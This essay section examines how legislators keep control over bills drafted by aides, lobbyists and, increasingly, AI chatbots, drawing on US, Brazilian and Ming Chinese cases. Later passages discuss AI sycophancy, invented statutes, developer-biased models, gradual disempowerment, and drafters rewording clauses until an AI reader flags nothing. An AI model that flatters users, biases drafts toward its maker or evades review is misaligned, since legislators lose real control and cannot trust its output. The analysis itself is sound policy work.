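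The threat is also weaker if Hale has nobody else to help her. A member with a full staff can easily drop a dishonest lobbyist, but a member like Whisnant, the Oregon legislator whose wife was part of his staff, would lose much of his ability to write bills. Members have the most power over their personal aides, whom they can replace at will. They have much less over legislative counsel, who serve the whole chamber, or over agency officials, whom Congress cannot dismiss just for giving slanted advice.

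Replacing drafters has drawbacks too. The House majority that cut committee staff in 1995 removed many people it had reason to think were loyal to the other party, but it also lost their knowledge of existing law.

There is almost no direct evidence on how well this safeguard works, partly because a threat that succeeds produces no dismissals to count. Researchers could trace the careers of aides or lobbyists whom members caught misleading them, but the members would first have to admit they had been misled.

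### Naming the author

After the 2019 investigation of copied bills, critics proposed making legislators reveal where their text came from. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Dawn Penich-Thacker, of the campaign group Save Our Schools Arizona, wanted each bill's notes to cite any model bill it used. Chris Taylor, a Democratic representative in Wisconsin, introduced a bill to make groups such as ALEC register as lobbyists, and to make both the groups and legislators report any travel the groups paid for.

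More than half of states keep drafting files confidential, including any emails, notes and earlier versions of a bill they contain. Under Illinois's drafting manual, this confidentiality covers who requested a bill and which alternatives the drafters rejected, even after a member has introduced the bill.

Wisconsin makes its drafting files public, and they have shown who was behind some legislation. In 2015 Governor Scott Walker claimed that his budget had mistakenly deleted language about improving people's lives beyond the classroom from the University of Wisconsin's mission statement, but the drafting file contained his own aides' request for the change. Another file, from 2014, showed that business groups had helped draft a bill making it harder to sue asbestos manufacturers, but the bill still became law.

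In California, a bill's "sponsor" is the organisation or person that asked a legislator to introduce it, and committee staff routinely name the sponsor in the analysis that members receive before voting. This hasn't made such bills rare. The San Jose Mercury News found that outside groups sponsored more than a third of all bills in the 2007–08 session, and that these bills were more likely than others to become law. That may be because groups choose causes that are likely to succeed, but naming the sponsor evidently doesn't deter many members.

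Disclosure probably helps members most when they know little else about a bill, just as knowing the insurance industry's position helped voters in Los Angeles. A member who sees a manufacturer's name on Hale's bill might look more closely at how it defines a seat belt. But a sponsor's name does not show who wrote a particular clause, and a group can avoid notice by working through a friendlier organisation.

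No study seems to have measured whether California's labels or Wisconsin's open files change which bills pass. A good test of open files would compare the use of model bills in a state that opened its drafting files partway through a decade with their use in states whose files stayed closed.

### Exposure and repeal

In February 2012 a neighbourhood watch volunteer in Florida shot dead Trayvon Martin, an unarmed 17-year-old. The case drew attention to the state's 2005 "stand your ground" law, which had removed the duty to retreat before using deadly force. ALEC had adopted a model bill based on that law after Florida passed it. Route Fifty recounts that activists responded by targeting the companies that supported ALEC.

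Coca-Cola, Kraft and McDonald's were among the companies that soon left ALEC. In April 2012 ALEC closed the task force responsible for its gun and voting bills. Internal documents that The Guardian published in late 2013 put the loss at about 60 corporate members and described a plan, the "Prodigal Son Project", to win many of them back.

The laws stayed in force. Florida legislators strengthened the state's statute in 2017 by requiring prosecutors to disprove a defendant's claim of self-defence at a pretrial hearing. Ohio and Arkansas passed similar laws in 2021.

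Companies could leave ALEC by sending a letter, but repealing a law takes majorities in both chambers and usually the governor's consent. If a repeal fails, the drafter's text stays in force, which gives its supporters the advantage. The campaign against ALEC is a poor test of whether exposure helps legislators regain control, because most of Florida's legislative majority seems to have wanted the law and so had no reason to undo it when the public learned more about its supporters.

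Indiana's religious freedom law of 2015 is a better test. It combined provisions similar to ones South Carolina and Texas had already enacted. One treated companies as people with religious rights, and another let them use religious freedom as a defence even in lawsuits between private parties. Jansa and colleagues report that critics soon pointed out that the combination could let businesses discriminate against gay customers. Legislators amended the law about a week after the governor signed it.

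Members who had misjudged a text would correct it this quickly, but so would members who had understood it perfectly and then faced a national boycott. Either way, exposure worked because it put pressure on the people who could change the law while the issue was still in the news.

### Which safeguards have the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for experience, because term limits removed it from some legislatures but not others, and because the budget figures measure what legislators changed in a draft someone else wrote. But the evidence is convincing only about governors, and the effect may fade as legislatures adapt.

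Staff, time and pay rank next. Studies of these resources cover more states and years, and they consistently show that legislatures with less of them rely more on outsiders, as Hertel-Fernandez also found with ALEC's bills. The resources rank lower because the studies measure copied words and new regulations, which are only indirect signs that legislators have lost control.

Rival drafters rank third among the things that help legislators keep control. The British study traced in detail how a second chamber changed government bills, but most of the other evidence comes from single cases, and the laboratory results are discouraging. Exposure ranks fourth, and the evidence from Indiana and Florida points in opposite directions.

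There are no good measurements of the effects of disclosure or of the power to punish a drafter. Disclosure would be fairly easy to study, since states already differ in what they publish. The power to punish is harder to study because a drafter who fears losing his job or his access will avoid the conduct researchers would need to observe. For the same reason, it may matter more than its place at the bottom suggests.

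## What the precedent shows about laws drafted by AI

The aides, officials and lobbyists who draft bills risk their jobs or their access if they mislead a legislator. A growing number of them now have a chatbot write some of the text, and a chatbot faces no such risk.

### Chatbots in Congress and the states

Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026) reported in August that the House Office of the Legislative Counsel was struggling with a flood of drafts that congressional offices and outside groups had generated with AI. Most came from general-purpose chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, and many were full of errors. According to The Next Web, one person who has advised the office on AI said its lawyers spend longer repairing these drafts than they would writing the bills from scratch.

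Some of the errors are wrong references to existing law. If Hale's bill amends subsection (b)(3) of a statute when it should amend (b)(4), it changes a rule she didn't mean to change. Nobody has published a count of such drafts, and one aide told Politico that using AI still feels taboo, so people tend not to mention it. Total requests to the office have grown only slightly, which suggests that any extra work comes from the time each draft takes to repair. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI among those that either chamber had voted on.

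Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, and software can catch many of the rest. The House office already uses a program that shows how a bill would change the US Code and returns an error when it cannot place a change. It may be harder to fix the fact that aides who draft with AI no longer have to learn an issue as deeply, a Politico finding relayed in Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. Writing out Hale's request as bullet points made her assistant think about deadlines and money. If he types one sentence into a chatbot and gets eleven pages back, the chatbot has filled in both. TaxProf Blog jokingly asks whether starting every tax-drafting prompt with "You are Ward Hussey" would solve the problem. Hussey questioned people about consequences before he wrote anything. A chatbot could do that too, but an aide in a hurry is unlikely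 to ask it to.

Internal House guidance lets staff use a chatbot to help write a bill but not to finalise it, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. Most of the staff the newspaper interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a person whom either chamber had disciplined for breaking them. Wilson, in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that staff at every training session on Capitol Hill are unsure what the House permits. In June an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's reply into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill, including the time and the words "Claude responded". Luna said she had not used AI to write the amendment itself.

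Some members have commissioned their own AI tool. The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, used a "Byrd Bot" to prepare a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, as Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reported. The bot generates text meant to comply with the Byrd Rule, the Senate restriction that critics invoked against the AI clause in 2025.

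State legislators have more reason than members of Congress to use chatbots, because many have almost no staff. South Dakota's legislature has about 60 people to help with research and drafting, the fewest in the country. Kent Roe, a farmland appraiser who serves in its House, said in The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) that he runs the first drafts of his bills through Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. In a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures, 44% of legislative staff said they used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. Most states had no official policy on staff use, according to Pluribus News (2025). Kansas does not restrict its legislators' use of chatbots, and one legislator told a committee that AI had helped write his remarks on artificial intelligence, Kansas News Service (2026) reported.

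### The water meters of Porto Alegre

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT. Ramiro Rosário, a councillor, had given the chatbot a 49-word request for a measure to stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He presented the result to his 35 colleagues without changing it or telling them where it came from. They approved it unanimously in October, and he revealed its origin after it took effect in November. He told the Associated Press that the council would never have put it to a vote if he had revealed this earlier.

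The text also included a provision Rosário had not requested, which gave the city 30 days to replace a stolen meter and exempted the resident from water bills if the city missed the deadline.

Rosário had real authority over the main policy, because a different request would have produced a different ordinance. He had not chosen the 30-day deadline in advance, but he liked it and could have removed it. His colleagues had a short text on a familiar subject, which they could have amended. They lacked only the knowledge that ChatGPT had written it. Los Angeles voters could learn from the insurance industry's support for a proposal because they knew what insurers wanted. The councillors would have learned much less about who stood to gain from knowing that ChatGPT wrote the ordinance. But they would have had a warning that perhaps nobody at the city had worked out what the deadline would cost.

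### Banning AI from replacing human decisions

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in California's Assembly, planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on 7 December that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). "AI is not the 4th branch of government," she said. The amendment would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human decisions in its creation, but Krell did not say how anyone would establish that, according to Focal News' *California Assemblymember Maggy Krell Proposes Constitutional Amendment to Bar AI From Replacing* (2026).

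A court applying the amendment would have to find out who decided what each clause should do, regardless of who or what typed it. ChatGPT wrote every word of Rosário's ordinance, but he had chosen its main provision. The amendment would not apply to a bill that a lobbyist wrote by hand for a sponsor who has no idea what it does. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned that such a measure needs to be precise about what it forbids and to whom.

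The penalty could also give legislators good reason to keep quiet about using AI, since an admission could bring down the whole law. Several have openly said they used ChatGPT to draft bills, including Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona Republican who used it for part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents a California district in Congress. Companies that disliked a statute would also have good reason to search its history for chatbot use.

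### Why keeping the vote is not enough

Drafters can control what a law says if members have no better alternative to vote for, as with Citigroup's clause, or if members miss what a clause does, as Greene said she had. Neither condition depends on the drafter being human. A state could therefore reserve every final vote for people, let AI systems prepare the options, and still end up with laws that its legislators' wishes did little to shape.

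This argument shows that legislators could lose their influence while keeping the vote, but not how likely that is. Two recent papers argue that the risk is serious.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people keep governments and economies roughly in line with their interests both through deliberate acts, such as voting, and by doing the work these systems depend on. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has to keep them productive and reasonably content. If it were funded by taxes on AI profits instead, it would have little incentive to ensure that citizens were represented. Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to lose value as human work becomes less necessary, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

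Legislatures also depend on people's work. Hale has her vote, but her bill also passes through aides, lawyers and engineers, any of whom can object, delay it or call a reporter. If AI systems did all their work, she would still have her vote but lose the people most likely to warn her. Kulveit and colleagues offer an argument about whole societies, not a measurement, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process they describe. Legislators could slow it in their own institutions by continuing to employ people.

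Chatbots may also influence what legislators want. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff surveyed said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Al Novstrup, a South Dakota legislator, told colleagues during a debate on off-label drugs that he was not qualified to know the answer, then read out parts of an AI-generated search summary. If Hale wants seat belts because a chatbot recommended them, the law may follow her wishes exactly, so her authority counts as real even though the chatbot shaped those wishes. Malbin's complaint about ambitious aides raised the same difficulty.

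### The emperor's red brush

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) finds a precedent in imperial China. In 1380 the first Ming emperor, Hongwu, abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. But no emperor could handle every report and request from provincial officials alone, and a new body, the Grand Secretariat, took over much of the work. Its secretaries read each document and attached a slip of paper with a proposed reply. The emperor then approved the reply or wrote another in red ink, which was his exclusive right. Niu quotes the dynasty's official history, which records that the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed and dismissed whatever they rejected.

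Suppose an emperor received 200 documents a day and needed one minute to approve a proposed reply but half an hour to work out his own. He could approve all the proposed replies in under three and a half hours, but working out his own would take 100 hours. Niu calls this kind of difference a "verification gap" and argues that AI widens it, because a fluent, well-formatted draft looks right even when it is wrong. Reliable drafts widen it too, because people who rarely find a mistake sensibly stop looking. Better AI drafts may therefore contain fewer errors but make the remaining ones less likely to be noticed.

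Niu also describes the earlier Tang dynasty, when palace eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor gained power by deciding which reports reached him first. Niu compares them to software that selects a few documents for a chatbot to summarise. A member who asks a chatbot how other states have regulated school buses sees the laws the software retrieved and may never learn about the others.

The Ming evidence is weaker than it looks. An emperor who approved every slip may have lost control, or his secretaries may have learned to propose only what he would accept, and the same is true of a legislator who never overrules her staff. The secretaries had reason to be careful, since emperors could punish them severely. In 1548 the Jiajing Emperor ordered the execution of Xia Yan, his former chief grand secretary. To tell the two explanations apart, historians would need to find cases in which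 an emperor was known to want something his secretaries opposed, and check whose view the reply reflected.

### What counts of AI failures can show

In Niu's data on governments from 2016 to 2024, countries with more capable and more digitised administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of AI in each country. Niu suggests that efficient administrations deal with failures internally, so fewer become public controversies.

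Capable administrations may also have fewer failures, or journalists may be less likely to hear about failures in some countries than in others. Niu presents the analysis as a limited check on whether the theory is plausible and does not claim to measure how safe the systems are.

The bigger difficulty for judging authority is that a count of recorded failures does not measure who controls decisions. A ministry where AI drafts every letter and nobody reads them could go years without a public failure, while a ministry with humans firmly in charge could still have a scandal over one faulty program.

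Niu's account of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is more relevant. The tax authority used an algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent applications, and it treated dual nationality as one sign of risk. Officials had the right to review individual files, but in practice families could not clear themselves once the software had flagged them. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had treated them with unprecedented injustice. The officials' right of review had become nominal, although they were applying rules to individual families, not voting on laws.

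A more direct study would collect AI drafts, the instructions behind them and the final texts. It would then count how often the text changed when the official or legislator wanted something the draft did not contain.

### Grounds for optimism

The history of human drafters also gives reasons to expect that legislators will cope with AI drafts. British ministers rewrote parts of their own bills under pressure from members. American states rejected most of the bills that legislators copied from ALEC's models, and the Senate removed the AI clause by 99 votes to 1. Those texts came from people with strong interests of their own, and text from a chatbot that has no client should be no harder to refuse.

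*Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) describes a small example from South Dakota in February 2026. Representative John Hughes, a lawyer who does not specialise in property tax, used Grok with Roe's help to fit a tax bill to the state's existing system. He told the committee he was "astounded" by the result. The committee rejected the bill that morning, then advanced one from Scott Odenbach, who apologised for having used AI too little. Legislators later amended Odenbach's bill and folded it into a compromise, which failed to win the Senate's support.

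Every bill in South Dakota also goes to the legislature's own lawyers before it is added to the session's list. Roe sees AI as the latest version of an old habit, since members have always taken text from other states and interest groups. "I think it's safe to say there are no original ideas," he told Hult. Calo takes a similar view of Congress. He says 20-year-old interns write a lot of its legislation and AI might do better than some of them. Senior staff and then members check those drafts and have many chances to change them. Several experts in McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* agreed.

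AI could even make legislators less dependent on outsiders. Lobbyists offer free labour mostly for causes with money behind them, but a chatbot can help Hale with any subject she chooses. The state legislators who relied most on ALEC had the least help of their own, so they have the most to gain. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House, told The Economist that she uses AI to check lobbyists' claims during committee hearings and has caught some of them lying.

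Legislators could also take back decisions they now leave to agencies. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* predicts that AI will help Congress write more detailed statutes, which would leave the executive branch less discretion. Hale's bill might set separate dates for large buses, small buses and buses on order, where an overworked office would have written "as soon as the Secretary finds practicable". Such detail has mattered more since the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in 2024. Noveck says that change has moved responsibility for complex regulation towards already stretched congressional offices.

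But if the legislators who vote for three dates did not choose them, a more detailed statute has only moved the decision from an agency to a chatbot. In all the optimistic cases, people noticed something they disliked and could act on it. Whether people will be able to do the same with laws drafted by AI depends on how AI drafters differ from human ones.

### A drafter with no job to lose

Hale's aide writes what she would accept partly because she can dismiss him. A lobbyist stays honest partly because he wants to see her again next year. She can drop a chatbot more easily than she can dismiss an aide, but that prospect doesn't make its next draft more honest. The company that makes it would hardly notice losing one office. Congress as a whole has more power over the company, as both a customer and a regulator.

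That relationship creates a conflict of interest when the bill concerns AI. Priestley told McQue that she worries a developer could shape its model's answers to suit its own policy interests. She tested this informally by asking a model about the harms of AI, and was surprised that it supplied evidence of them. Bias in a draft would be harder to see than a refusal to discuss the subject. For example, the draft might define "AI system" in a way that leaves out one company's product, much as a belt manufacturer might define "seat belt" to fit its own patent.

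On the other hand, legislators can test an AI drafter in a way that they cannot test a person. Nobody can find out what Hale's assistant would have written last year if she had wanted something else, but her office can give a chatbot a request a hundred times, changing the deadline from two years to ten or the coverage from new buses to all buses, and compare the results. If the definition of "new school bus" exempts existing models every time, whatever she asks for, she has found a clause that she does not control. The test covers only the points that somebody thinks to vary, and it is reliable only if the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary work.

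A chatbot can also be too agreeable. Niu cites research showing that language models tend to agree with users' stated opinions even when those opinions are wrong. Priestley thinks legislators are especially vulnerable to this because they are often looking for material to support a bill they already want to pass. If manufacturers cannot test new seats within three years, Hale needs a drafter who will tell her so before she announces the deadline.

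Outsiders also rely on people to reveal who writes laws. Somebody gave The New York Times the emails about Citigroup's draft, and somebody leaked ALEC's papers. If a chatbot does the drafting, fewer people see an awkward instruction and can reveal it. But a chatbot conversation can leave a complete written record, whereas a phone call between an aide and an agency usually leaves none. A state such as Wisconsin, which opens its drafting files to the public, could add the prompts and replies. Readers could then compare what a member asked for with what she got, evidence that most studies of human drafters have lacked.

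### Many drafts from a few models

Rival drafts protect legislators, and AI makes them much easier to produce. A minority party with two aides on a subject could write an alternative school-bus bill in an afternoon. But members gain little unless the majority lets them vote on it.

The rivals may also be less independent than they look. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* reports that the House has conditionally approved tools including Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and the Senate has approved the first three. Hundreds of lobby groups and both parties' staff may end up using the same handful of models. They will still want different things and give the models different instructions, but their drafts are likely to share mistakes.

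Suppose three offices each check Hale's bill, and each has a 20% chance of missing the exemption for existing bus models. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If all three rely on one model and it fails the same way for each, the chance is 20%. Even if only half of each office's misses come from a weakness in the shared model, the chance is about 10%, more than twelve times the figure for independent checks.

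Asking the same model repeatedly does not solve this. Roe told Hult that he puts a question to Grok ten times and trusts the answer if nine replies are very similar. This filters out random mistakes, but a model that consistently misreads a statute will give him ten matching wrong answers. John McCullough, who heads South Dakota's Legislative Research Council, asked an AI tool about an obscure legislative question, and it cited a South Dakota law that did not exist. When he objected, it attributed the law to North Dakota, where it did not exist either. He caught both errors by checking the statutes.

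Shared models might also make laws more alike. Calo points out that the models learn from existing laws, so members who rely on them may find it harder to depart from past practice. When Priestley used AI to study how states protect the data they hold, it pointed her to a California statute. She consulted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and then introduced a bill based on California's. She made her own decision, but the software had influenced which state's law she started from.

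Outside groups can use the same tools to produce far more text. ALEC's bills were traceable because legislators left long passages unchanged. A group with a chatbot could reword a model bill separately for each of the fifty states, and software that looks for shared phrases would find almost nothing. Lawyers in the House drafting office can consult only a limited number of sponsors, no matter how quickly aides and lobbyists generate drafts. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, expects its volume problem to get much worse. Policy staff in Vermont have raised the possibility that a lobbyist's AI-written amendment could go straight to a committee chair and become law without a lawyer reviewing it. Priestley, who described this concern to McQue, knew of no case where it had happened.

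### An AI that reads the bill

AI can reduce the work of reading legislation as well as writing it. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lobbyists can digest the annual defence bill with "just a few clicks", while congressional aides still search through it by hand. Closing that gap could make checking a bill worth a member's time.

Zachary Florman, who works for a California congresswoman, built such a reader in his spare time. His bot monitors the House floor schedule for new bills, summarises them, lists arguments for and against, and gives page numbers so that people can check its work. It also flags special rules that rewrite a bill, which busy members and staff can easily miss.

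The 1,000-page bill described earlier has a 0.3 chance of containing a clause that Hale would give up 100 hours of work to avoid. Suppose an AI reader lists the ten passages most likely to trouble her, and an aide needs an hour to check them. If the reader catches 80% of bad clauses, that hour is worth spending even on the House floor, where she has only a 0.05 chance of getting a clause removed. The hour is not worth spending there if the reader misses the same kinds of problems as the model that wrote the bill and catches only 10%.

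| AI reader | Bad clauses caught | Value of the aide's hour on the floor | Value in a committee markup | Chance of a bad clause after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the drafter | 80% | 1.2 hours | 12 hours | 8% |
| Same blind spots as the drafter | 10% | 0.15 hours | 1.5 hours | 28% |

The figures are illustrative, and they assume the reader never misses a bad clause that it has listed and never reports one that is not there. The last column is the most worrying because Hale may find a report of "no problems found" equally reassuring from either reader. Such a report should lower her estimate of the danger from 30% to 8% if it comes from an independent reader, but should barely change it if it comes from the other.

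Using a model from a different company would help, though models trained on similar text may still share weaknesses. Hale's office should also give the reader her original instructions. If the reader has only the assistant's summary, which describes the bill as requiring belts on all new buses, it is less likely to detect that the definition does something else. Hale should also know who runs the reader, because a tool that party leaders operate for their members might describe a bill the way those leaders do.

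A drafter with access to the reader can run his bill through it, see which clauses it flags, and reword them until it flags nothing. The exemption for existing buses might pass on the fifth attempt. Offices could guard against this by using several readers, changing them without notice, or having a human lawyer check a sample of clean reports. Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a related test in which researchers compare the errors that trained people and language models find in the same drafts.

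Waiting for an AI reader that makes no mistakes would also have drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service has tested AI on bill summaries for years and still has a backlog of thousands of bills. Wilson blames excessive caution, noting that the acting Librarian of Congress had said the service could not risk a single invented fact or bad citation. That standard makes sense for an official summary that members will rely on, but less for a list of pages that an aide should look at, because without the list, usually nobody looks at any.

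An AI that reads bills helps members more when they can act on what it finds. On the night of the 2025 budget vote, an AI could have read the 1,037 pages in minutes and pointed Greene to pages 278 and 279 while she could still demand a change. In 2014, an AI would have told the opponents of Citigroup's clause nothing new, and they would still have had no separate vote on it.
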